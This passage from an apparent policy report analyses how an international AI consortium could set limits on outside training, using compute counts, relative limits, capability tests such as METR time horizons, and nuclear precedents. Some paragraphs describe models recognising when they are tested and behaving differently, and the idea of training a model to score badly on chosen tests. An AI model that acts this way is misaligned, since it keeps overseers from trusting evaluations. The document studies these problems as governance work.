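| Work | FLOP | MIRI's definition | European Commission | Keep the Future Human |
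|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 6 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | 4 × 10²⁴ | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Training the older model | 3 × 10²⁵ | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| **Total** | | **8.4 × 10²⁴** | **1.24 × 10²⁵** | **4.24 × 10²⁵** |
| **Limit of 10²⁵** | | **Below** | **Above** | **Above** |

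The figure for MIRI's definition adds the base run and the reinforcement learning together. If the two counted as separate runs, the developer would be even further below the limit. The work that California's law names also comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴.

The Commission's result depends on details that have no effect on the finished model. If only the selected synthetic data counted, the total would fall to 9.4 × 10²⁴ and the model would be legal. Publishing the synthetic data would reduce the total to 8.4 × 10²⁴. Without either change, a developer who honestly estimated the total at 9.6 × 10²⁴ would still be within the 30 per cent margin of error. That margin is reasonable for a reporting duty, but a consortium would have to decide whether to accept an estimate so close to the threshold for a ban.

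### The price of completeness

A recursive count needs records from everyone whose models contributed. Curl (2025) gives the example of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. Alibaba has not disclosed the compute used to train Qwen, so a company that fine-tunes it and the regulator may both be unable to tell whether the total exceeds California's threshold.

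Curl thinks SB 53 probably counts the original model's compute toward a fine-tuned model's total. Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might then become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. Curl would keep the cumulative count but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business. That limit is sensible for a disclosure law but would suit a consortium less well, because how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on its owner's main business.

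Aguirre's method counts much more than one known base model. Web pages now contain a great deal of AI-written text, and unlike the Commission's method, Aguirre's has no exception for public data. It also has no discount for small contributions. If a developer's web data included a few unedited pages written by Grok 4, the new model's total would include Grok 4's entire training compute, which Epoch AI estimates is half of Aguirre's cap. The developer would have no practical way to find those pages or to show that they made no difference.

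Counting AI-written code may increase training totals further. Scher and colleagues report that some large technology companies attribute a substantial fraction of their code to AI. If a coding model wrote part of a training program, changing its output could change the new model, so on a strict reading the coding model's training compute counts too. Nearly every new model's total would then include the totals of the strongest coding assistants, and the count would no longer distinguish a university's small model from a frontier one.

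Better records would help with some of this. *Keep the Future Human* proposes starting with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually requiring a cryptographically certified total for each model output. A developer could then look up the totals of the models it used instead of reconstructing their history. But this would not help with models that predate the system, or with text whose origin nobody recorded.

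Casper and colleagues accept estimates if developers submit itemised reports explaining them and any exemptions. They propose a separate limit on development costs. A developer who buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute was used to produce them, but the bill shows what they cost.

Tracing computation across companies is much harder than counting all of it inside one. An inspector with access to a developer's data centres can measure everything the chips do, including failed runs and generating synthetic data, without deciding what each operation was for. A consortium could require that full count and leave out the training of other organisations' models. It would then need a separate rule about which of those models developers may build on or learn from.

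## Limits set relative to the consortium's best model

A relative limit moves with the consortium's own progress. It lets outsiders train models with up to some fraction of the compute in the consortium's largest run, or models that score at least a set margin below its best model. This keeps the limit from falling further behind the frontier every year, as a fixed limit does. No published consortium plan sets out a relative limit in full, so the formulas and worked cases below are only illustrations.

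### How the limit would move

For training compute, the rule would be:

outside limit = f × C

C is the training compute of the largest run the consortium has completed, and f is a fraction such as one tenth. For capability, the rule would be:

highest permitted score = S − g

S is the score of the consortium's best model on some agreed scale, and g is the gap in points.

Suppose the consortium's largest run uses 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about the estimated size of the largest runs today, and that this amount grows fourfold each year. Its best model scores 160 and gains 16 points a year. An authority sets the outside limits at the start of each year, using a fraction of one tenth and a gap of 8 points.

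| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium's largest run (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 6.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Outside compute limit (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Consortium's best score | 160 | 176 | 192 |
| Highest permitted outside score | 152 | 168 | 184 |

By year 3, an outsider could lawfully use more compute than the consortium used in year 1. At fourfold annual growth, a tenfold gap lasts about 20 months (log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years). The 8-point gap lasts only six months. A relative limit therefore reserves any given kind of model only until the consortium has moved far enough ahead.

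The founders would also need a starting point for the limit, because a new consortium would have no model to take a tenth of. They could use the largest training run that anyone has completed. This would suit a consortium that takes over the leading companies' work, but not MAGIC, which would start again from models at the level of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If MAGIC's first model used the same amount, a tenth of it would be about 1,900 times less than the largest runs use today.

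### The nearest written rules

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's limit as training methods improve, whether or not MAGIC had advanced. They cite an earlier set of rules that has two thresholds, applies to all developers and involves no consortium. Beyond the "Frontier" threshold, state or international inspectors must oversee a run and can pause it. Beyond the "Horizon" threshold, nobody may carry out a run unless a supermajority of an expert board and every participating government agree.

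Despite its name, the Frontier threshold isn't tied to the best existing model. Both thresholds rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that the end of a pause doesn't bring a sudden jump in capabilities. The expert board can vote to lower them quickly if someone discovers a more efficient way to train. A developer could look up next year's limit on such a schedule, but couldn't look up a relative limit in advance because it depends on runs the consortium hasn't finished. However, the thresholds would keep rising even if the most advanced developer had stopped because of a danger, unless the board stepped in.

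Intelsat for AGI would set the limit for outsiders itself. It could tie that limit to its own largest training run, but Forethought's draft treaty doesn't require it to.

The closest any government has come to a moving boundary is an American export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, would have required a licence to send the parameters of certain models abroad. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models with published weights, and also any closed model less powerful than the best published one. In effect:

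threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and P

P is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to steal a model weaker than one they could download. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* observed that this definition let the threshold "float upwards" as developers published stronger open-weight models.

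Calculating P would have been awkward, because the number of operations needed depends on whose methods one assumes. BIS noted that companies with closed models had private techniques for getting more capability from the same compute. An exporter could classify its own model or ask BIS to do it.

The same rule also set a moving limit on chips. BIS estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models over the next three years. It then set allowances for approved data-centre operators in many countries to trail that estimate by about 12 months. Each operator's allowance per country would have grown from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. Publishing the figures in advance made the limit predictable, but the actual gap would have depended on the accuracy of the forecast.

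Neither mechanism had a real test. Most companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the agency began rescinding it on 13 May and told its staff not to enforce it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) now lists the rule as defunct.

### How many models each kind of limit covers

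The best argument for a relative limit from a regulator's point of view is a steady workload. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models different thresholds would cover up to 2028. They projected the total compute available for AI, set aside a share for training, and spread that share across models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with varying assumptions. These are their median results, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets:

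| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total to date | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total to date | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The counts for the fixed thresholds are cumulative, while the count for the relative threshold includes only new models, which exaggerates the contrast. Subtracting the previous year's median from each year's gives about 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028. The yearly number still doubles, while the count for the relative threshold stays at about 15.

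Some of this stability comes from the method. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute among model sizes, relative to the largest, much as they did before. The observed counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within their model's intervals, but they had used data from those years to build it. Their database also leaves out many smaller models.

The forecast was made with in mind a reporting duty under which a regulator might fix the reference model for three months at a time. A consortium's ban would change what developers build, so the forecast can only suggest how many projects would have to shrink, stop or seek permission.

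Kumar and Manning add that the choice between the two kinds of threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute size or its size relative to the frontier. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is still dangerous even if a stronger model exists elsewhere. A relative limit is easier to justify as a way to protect the consortium's lead.

### The lead a consortium needs

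A lead lets a consortium stop and repair a fault without being overtaken by a rival, such as a country that never joined or a secret project that ignores the limit. This is MacAskill's main reason for wanting training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. In Forethought's plan, the larger runs would also make companies want to work for the project.

If a rival's training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the recent pace at the frontier, the rival would need eight to ten months to close a threefold gap and 17 to 20 months to close a tenfold one. Either lead would be long enough for the pauses of a few months that MacAskill has in mind, provided that the rival's methods were no better than the project's.

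Building such a lead through spending alone would be expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that governments would easily put that much into a single project, let alone $10 trillion. Limiting outsiders can create the same lead for less money. If outsiders may use only a third as much compute as the project, it has a threefold lead even when its training runs are no larger than a company's would have been without the limit.

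The two methods also interact, because how much a limit of one tenth restricts a company depends on how much the consortium spends. If the consortium's runs are ten times larger than the leading company's would have been, the limit lets that company carry on as planned. If they are three times larger, it cuts the company's run to 30 per cent of its planned size.

### A capability gap in numbers

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about the same size.

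A consortium that set its gap at 8 points would therefore reserve about one such step, or four months of progress. The worked case gives six months because progress is slower there, and a gap fixed in points gives less time as progress speeds up. If a secret rival kept up the faster pace, it would close the gap before a six-month pause ended.

Ordinary competition has rarely produced a long lead. GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. A consortium that wanted a year's lead would probably have to restrict its rivals or greatly outspend them.

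An 8-point gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In Epoch AI's table from around June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 (confidence interval 158.2 to 169.2) and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 (149.0 to 159.7). Their intervals overlap even though the scores are more than 8 points apart. Newer models have since scored higher, but the same difficulty would arise wherever the limit was set.

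A model's score can also change even if the model stays the same. Suppose GPT-5.5 Pro had been the consortium's best model and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had belonged to an outsider. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35, which would have set the limit at 151.35. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, so it would have been illegal. In the later version, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.29, which raises the limit to 153.29. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.41, so it would be legal by almost two points.

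A treaty could avoid this by freezing the scores on a certain date or adding a margin for error. The limit would still have the general weaknesses of capability tests.

A limit on compute avoids those problems but doesn't guarantee a gap in capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released nine months after Grok 4, used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the speculative estimate for Grok 4. If Grok 4 had been the consortium's largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have been well within a limit of one tenth of Grok 4's compute, yet it scores almost 3 points higher.

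### When the consortium advances, pauses or hides its work

The case for letting the limit rise is that the consortium can study each generation of models before others build it. BIS made a similar argument for the Diffusion Rule, which was meant to give governments time to understand new models and develop safeguards before the models spread. A rising limit works if people can find and fix each generation's dangers before others build it.

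A limit set relative to the consortium's best model fails if safeguards can't contain a dangerous capability. Suppose the consortium learns that its year 1 model can help people make biological weapons and that no safeguard reliably prevents this. Under the limit in the worked case, outsiders could still train with as much compute by year 3. The consortium could hold them back only by changing the formula or giving up larger runs itself, because every advance it made, however safely, would raise the limit and bring outsiders closer to the danger.

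A pause has the opposite effect. If the consortium stopped after its year 2 run, the outside limit would stay at 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for as long as the pause lasted. This would help somewhat, because no law-abiding company could overtake the consortium by outspending it. But companies already at the limit could not train anything larger, and their governments might press the consortium to resume before it was ready. That pressure could become intense under MAGIC, whose pauses could last for years. The consortium's lead would still shrink during a pause, because a compute limit doesn't stop outsiders from improving their methods.

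A relative limit would also reveal the size of the consortium's largest run, since anyone who knows the fraction can divide the limit by it. If the fraction were one-tenth and the limit rose from 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, every government would know that the consortium had completed a run of 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC's scientists sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, but those agreements would do little to hide the size of a run that anyone could calculate from the limit.

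The consortium could reveal less by changing the limit once a year and in large steps, or by counting only the models it has released. Outsiders would then have to accept a limit based on an old model without knowing how far ahead the consortium was.

Such secrecy would make it easier for the consortium to misstate how advanced its best model is. Intelsat for AGI would sell access to its models, so it might understate its progress to hold back competitors. A consortium under pressure from members with large AI companies might instead overstate its progress to let those companies train bigger models.

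The consortium could, without lying, raise the limit by carrying out a huge run of little scientific value, or keep it low by dividing a run into parts. The largest run also may not produce the best model. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, although GPT-5 scores higher. If one consortium owned both models, a limit of one tenth would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on the larger run but 6.6 × 10²⁴ based on the better model.

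Inspectors from several governments could check the consortium's chips and apply the same counting rules to it as to everyone else. They would have more trouble checking a capability limit, because the consortium could test its model with too little reasoning time or train it to do badly on the chosen tests.

### Adding a ceiling

The obvious repair is to combine the relative limit with an absolute ceiling, K:

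outside limit = the smaller of f × C and K

With a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limits in the worked case become 4 × 10²⁶ in year 1 and 10²⁷ in years 2 and 3. If the ceiling is low enough, it keeps outsiders from following the consortium to dangerous levels of compute. Once the limit reaches the ceiling, the other problems mostly disappear too: a pause by the consortium no longer holds outsiders back, the published limit no longer reveals the size of new runs, and overstating the best model has no effect. Understating it would lower the limit only if the consortium claimed that its largest run was below 10²⁸ FLOP.

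But by then the rule is a fixed limit and has the same problems as any other. The relative part affects the limit only while the consortium is small, or later if the authority raises the ceiling.

The combination is most useful when the authority considers raising the ceiling. The authority could raise it only with evidence that larger models are safe in outsiders' hands, and the fraction would still preserve the consortium's lead. The Horizon threshold offers one possible procedure, which requires a supermajority of experts and the consent of every government. That is a strong safeguard, but it would let any one government block an increase indefinitely.

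The Diffusion Rule set its threshold at the larger of two numbers, so a strong open-weight model could raise the threshold but never lower it. That made sense for a rule against theft, but if a consortium's rule worked the same way, publishing one dangerous model would make it legal for everyone to train new ones just as strong.

A consortium deciding whether to raise the ceiling would have some experience to draw on, because it would already have trained models of the size the new ceiling would allow. That experience would be a limited guide to what outsiders might build, since they could use the same compute with different data and methods and leave out the consortium's safeguards.

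## Definitions based on what a model can do

A capability definition sets the boundary by what a model can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used. It can cover a small model with a dangerous ability and exempt a large one that only forecasts the weather. A limit based only on FLOP cannot make this distinction. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the finished system, but they base their prohibition on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

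### Four definitions

Under MacAskill's test, from Forethought's draft treaty, a training run outside the consortium that exceeds the compute limit must not give the model "the capability to meaningfully automate AI R&D" (research and development). A model with that capability could help build its own successors, and a developer could run many copies of it at once, so an outsider who had one might catch up with the consortium. The test depends on what the model can do, so a company could not pass by promising to sell the model only to hospitals. The treaty does not define "meaningfully", although how many models the test would rule out depends on that word.

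The same draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would rule on when someone had built such a system. The treaty is interim, and members must replace it within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. The ruling would only start that five-year period and would not determine what outsiders may build. As a boundary for outside work, this definition would take effect too late, since a model could speed up AI research long before it could do nearly every job more cheaply than people.

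Aguirre sees the most acute risks in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of capability and intelligence as competence at tasks. *Keep the Future Human*, which does not propose a consortium, would apply the strictest developer liability only to systems with all three. That excludes a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, a limited personal assistant, which is general and autonomous but weak, and a powerful system that only answers questions, which lacks autonomy.

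A consortium could reserve systems that combine all three properties and leave the rest to outsiders. Outside developers could then stay legal by leaving out one of the three. But each property is a matter of degree, and Aguirre concedes that no existing definition will get everyone to agree on whether AGI exists.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, and a consortium that reserved only such systems would leave everything weaker to its competitors. Scher and colleagues use the definition to state the treaty's purpose, and rely on compute limits and research restrictions to govern what developers may do. The treaty also forbids work that materially advances towards superintelligence, and they want to stop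 before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues reserve systems of "tolerable" risk for their joint laboratory. They define risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. In their proposal, a political council decides how much risk to accept, and a scientific commission uses capability tests and proxies such as compute to estimate how much risk each type of system poses. For the acceptable level, they point to other industries such as nuclear power, where plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, thinks it is useful to name an unacceptable level of risk because doing so forces people to decide how much they will accept.

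The estimates are the weak point. Suppose the council lets companies build systems whose yearly chance of catastrophe is below one in 10,000, and three groups of scientists estimate the chance for a new model at one in a million, one in 50,000 and one in 2,000. Because the most cautious estimate prevails, the model would go to the laboratory even though two of the three groups consider it safe enough for a company.

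The four definitions can disagree about the same product. Take an agent that writes and tests software for days without help:

| Source | Test | Result for the software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Could it meaningfully automate AI research? | Probably reserved if its training exceeds the compute limit, since much AI research is programming |
| Keep the Future Human | Does it combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence? | Outside the most dangerous group if its skills stop at software |
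| Scher and colleagues | Could it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity? | Not a superintelligence, but still subject to the limits on training compute |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | How likely and how severe is the harm it could cause? | Licensed or reserved, depending on the estimate |

### The timing problem

Evaluators can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists. If an outside developer's model turns out to be over the boundary, the developer already has what the rule was supposed to keep from outsiders.

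Deleting the model would not be enough, because a developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to another government. Peter Barnett of MIRI gives the reasons in *The Closing Window*, which is about a prohibition. Developers train a frontier model as many copies on different chips and save many checkpoints (snapshots of the parameters) during training. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the trained model.

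A consortium could take over an outsider's forbidden model, but it would not know whether it had the only copy. The consortium's lead would also offer less protection if the model could do AI research, since the outsider could use it to catch up.

The consortium could act earlier by forecasting a model's abilities from smaller runs. Suppose a developer trains models with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and they complete 2, 5 and 12 per cent of a set of AI-research tasks. The developer now wants to train one with 10²⁷ FLOP. If the success rate keeps growing by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, the new model will complete about 72 per cent of the tasks. If the rate follows an S-shaped curve, which fits the three results equally well, the model will complete about 48 per cent. With a boundary at 60 per cent, the consortium would reserve the run under the first forecast but allow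 it under the second.

A consortium could learn which kind of curve to trust by checking forecasts against its own larger runs, which no one could do under a universal ban. The results would be less useful for forecasting what outsiders' models can do if those outsiders used different data and methods.

Another way is to test checkpoints during training and halt the run if necessary, as MIRI's draft allows. Inspectors would have to stop the run before the model reaches the boundary, because each checkpoint is itself a model that someone could copy. They would need a margin for errors in the test and another for what the model may learn before the next test. Early checkpoints also have not been through post-training, so they may seem less capable than the finished model will be.

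MIRI's third answer is a legal rule in its draft treaty, which treats any unauthorised development that breaks the treaty's limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A government that found an illegal run of 10²⁵ FLOP would only have to show how much compute the run used and that nobody had approved it, not what the model could do or what its developer intended. This matters because Scher and colleagues expect that parties might have to disable the chips of a state that keeps violating the agreement.

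A consortium could adopt the same presumption for unauthorised runs above its own compute limit. The presumption would avoid arguments about intent, but it would treat a careless university like a secret weapons programme unless the penalties distinguished between them. It would also not cover a dangerous model trained within the limit.

### What current tests can measure

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed:

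log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × (log h − log t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so METR calls h the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours.

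In November 2025 METR used this measure to help judge whether OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a risk through automating AI research. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and concluded that the risk was low. The estimate was precise enough for that purpose, but a boundary would need a more precise one. Under a four-hour limit, the model would have been legal at the best estimate but illegal at the top of the range.

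The best models' time horizons have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the range for this model covers nearly nine months of progress.

Checkpoint tests would need a large margin, because the upper end of the same range is 2.16 times the best estimate. Suppose the boundary is 16 hours and a model's horizon can grow by half between tests. To be reasonably sure of stopping in time, inspectors would have to halt the run when the estimated horizon reached about five hours (16 ÷ (2.16 × 1.5)). The developer would lose more than two-thirds of the horizon that the law appeared to allow.

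Longer tasks are harder to measure because people take so long to do them. In its January 2026 task suite, METR (2026) measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, and described its confidence intervals as still very wide. Statistical choices also affect the estimates. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent.

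In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time it takes a human increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A boundary between 2 and 30 minutes would be nearly useless, because a small improvement could carry a model across the whole range.

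METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They do better at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers during reinforcement learning.

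This unevenness makes MacAskill's test harder to apply. AI research includes programming, which models do well, and choosing which experiments are worth running, which they do less well. A model that can do only the programming might still speed up a research team a great deal.

METR has also tried to measure that speed-up directly. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than researchers' own impressions, but the study was a pilot with one task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI.

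Evidence from inside a company covers real research but is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually extensive access. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

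Given these findings, where the reserved frontier begins depends on what "meaningfully" means. If a model meaningfully automates research when it greatly speeds up a team, the leading commercial models may already qualify, and a consortium would have to reserve their successors. If a model has to replace a researcher, the current leaders may not qualify. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

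Leading laboratories have set more specific thresholds for their own models. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "High" threshold at a model that helps its researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Its "Critical" threshold was fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be a pace, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to produce as it did in 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

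A consortium could replace "meaningfully" with these more definite thresholds, but they depend on each company's own staff and past pace, which a rival government cannot easily observe. A model also meets OpenAI's several-month criterion only after it has done much of the research that the boundary was meant to prevent.

The companies' safety frameworks do not always specify how the companies will apply their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the frameworks on many criteria, gives one company 25 per cent on whether it had shown that its safeguards would be sufficient. The company promised evaluations but did not explain how it would conduct them or what result would be good enough.

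Test results are becoming even harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, reported more signs of this awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, so a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability.

Models' awareness of testing puts low scores in doubt, and a boundary relies on low scores to clear models for outside use. This undermines an otherwise useful rule of thumb from the researcher Luca Righetti, discussed by Scholefield and colleagues, that low scores should be more informative than high ones. The reasoning is that a model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous.

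### Compute first, then capability

Many researchers would combine the two kinds of boundary. Scholefield and colleagues trace the idea to Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argued in 2024 that training compute can serve as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk. A regulator would then examine those models more closely. For a consortium, the rule would be:

reserved if C > T and A ≥ B

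Only developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold must show inspectors what their models can do. The work is reserved if the model's measured ability reaches a set level. MacAskill's draft treaty already has this form, with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP and the ability to automate AI research as the set level.

The filter keeps the number of tests manageable and lets most developers know in advance that they are safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends compute thresholds mainly as an easy way to find developers who may need more scrutiny. It advises against using them alone, partly because they don't account for how people distribute and use a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise treats compute as a useful first screen that doesn't govern what happens after training. Researchers disagree, however. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*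 (2025) finds that some favour well-designed compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only with more direct measures of risk.

The two-step rule's weakness is that nobody tests models below T. DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscores the much larger Grok 4 but used only about a hundredth of MacAskill's limit. If a model of that size could automate AI research, the draft treaty would allow any outsider to train it.

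*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes placing a model in the highest tier that any of several measures indicates. High training compute would set a minimum tier, but low compute would not rule out a higher one, and tests for dangerous capabilities should carry the most weight at the upper boundary. This would catch a small but dangerous model if someone tested it, so an authority would have to test many more models or find another way to choose which small ones to test.

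*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development rather than a consortium, reverses the two steps. Compute alone would trigger the pause, because tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones. The authority would use evaluations to help set the compute limit, with a substantial safety margin because evaluations are imprecise. Developers would know before training whether a run was allowed, and no single test result could make a run legal. However, even a harmless model would be prohibited if it exceeded the limit.

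A consortium could use both arrangements at different levels of compute. Between a lower and an upper limit, tests would decide whether an outsider could proceed. Above the upper limit, the consortium would reserve the work for itself whatever the tests found, which would limit the damage a mistaken test could do. The timing problem would remain between the two limits, where inspectors would need the forecasts, checkpoints and safety margins described above.

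### Who has to prove it

When tests are this imprecise, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. The model discussed earlier, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, could be on either side of the four-hour limit. The application would therefore be rejected if the developer had to show that the model is below the limit, but the model would be cleared if the consortium had to show that it is above.

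Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proving safety on developers, which is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic and the developer has the most information. But Scholefield and colleagues report that in 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute said evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Until tests improve, a strict requirement to prove safety would in effect ban everything it covers.

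Aguirre divides the burden of proof. A developer who wants to avoid strict liability must make a safety case, for instance by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or sufficiently controllable. A judge could also halt work that was clearly in the danger zone, which implies that whoever asked for the order would have to show the danger.

Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers and the public. One example is a randomised trial of whether AI lets non-experts make a biological weapon. METR's pilot applies the same idea to AI research on a small scale. Such trials would be persuasive, but they need a finished or nearly finished model and many hours of people's time. Even METR's ordinary measurements may come out some time after a model's release, or not at all, according to its *Task-Completion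 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

MacAskill's draft does not say what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. The organisation granting approval would also be the applicant's main competitor, so it would have a commercial reason to find that a promising outside model could automate research, and the word "meaningfully" is vague enough to let it. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty without a consortium, under which an international network of AI safety institutes would conduct audits and could pause development. If a consortium accepted such a network's rulings, outside developers would not have to prove their case to a rival.

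## Nuclear precedents: dangerous activities and enrichment levels

After the Second World War, governments had to draw a similar boundary around atomic energy. In 1946 American planners proposed reserving the most dangerous activities for an international authority and leaving the rest open to everyone. Their plan never took effect, and the nuclear controls that states later adopted rely more on measured quantities, such as how far a country has enriched its uranium.

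### Safe and dangerous activities

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants to study how the world could control atomic energy. They were the chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb; and three business executives. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself.

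*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspectors could not keep the peace while each country ran its own atomic plants, because no inspectorate could police the resulting rivalry. It proposed that nations and their citizens lose the legal right to carry out any "intrinsically dangerous" activities.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also rejected a complete monopoly. Its chapter on safe and dangerous work says that such a broad ban would disrupt industry and that the plan might lose its public support as a result. Open work outside the Authority would also keep its experts in touch with other scientists and counter "bureaucratic inbreeding".

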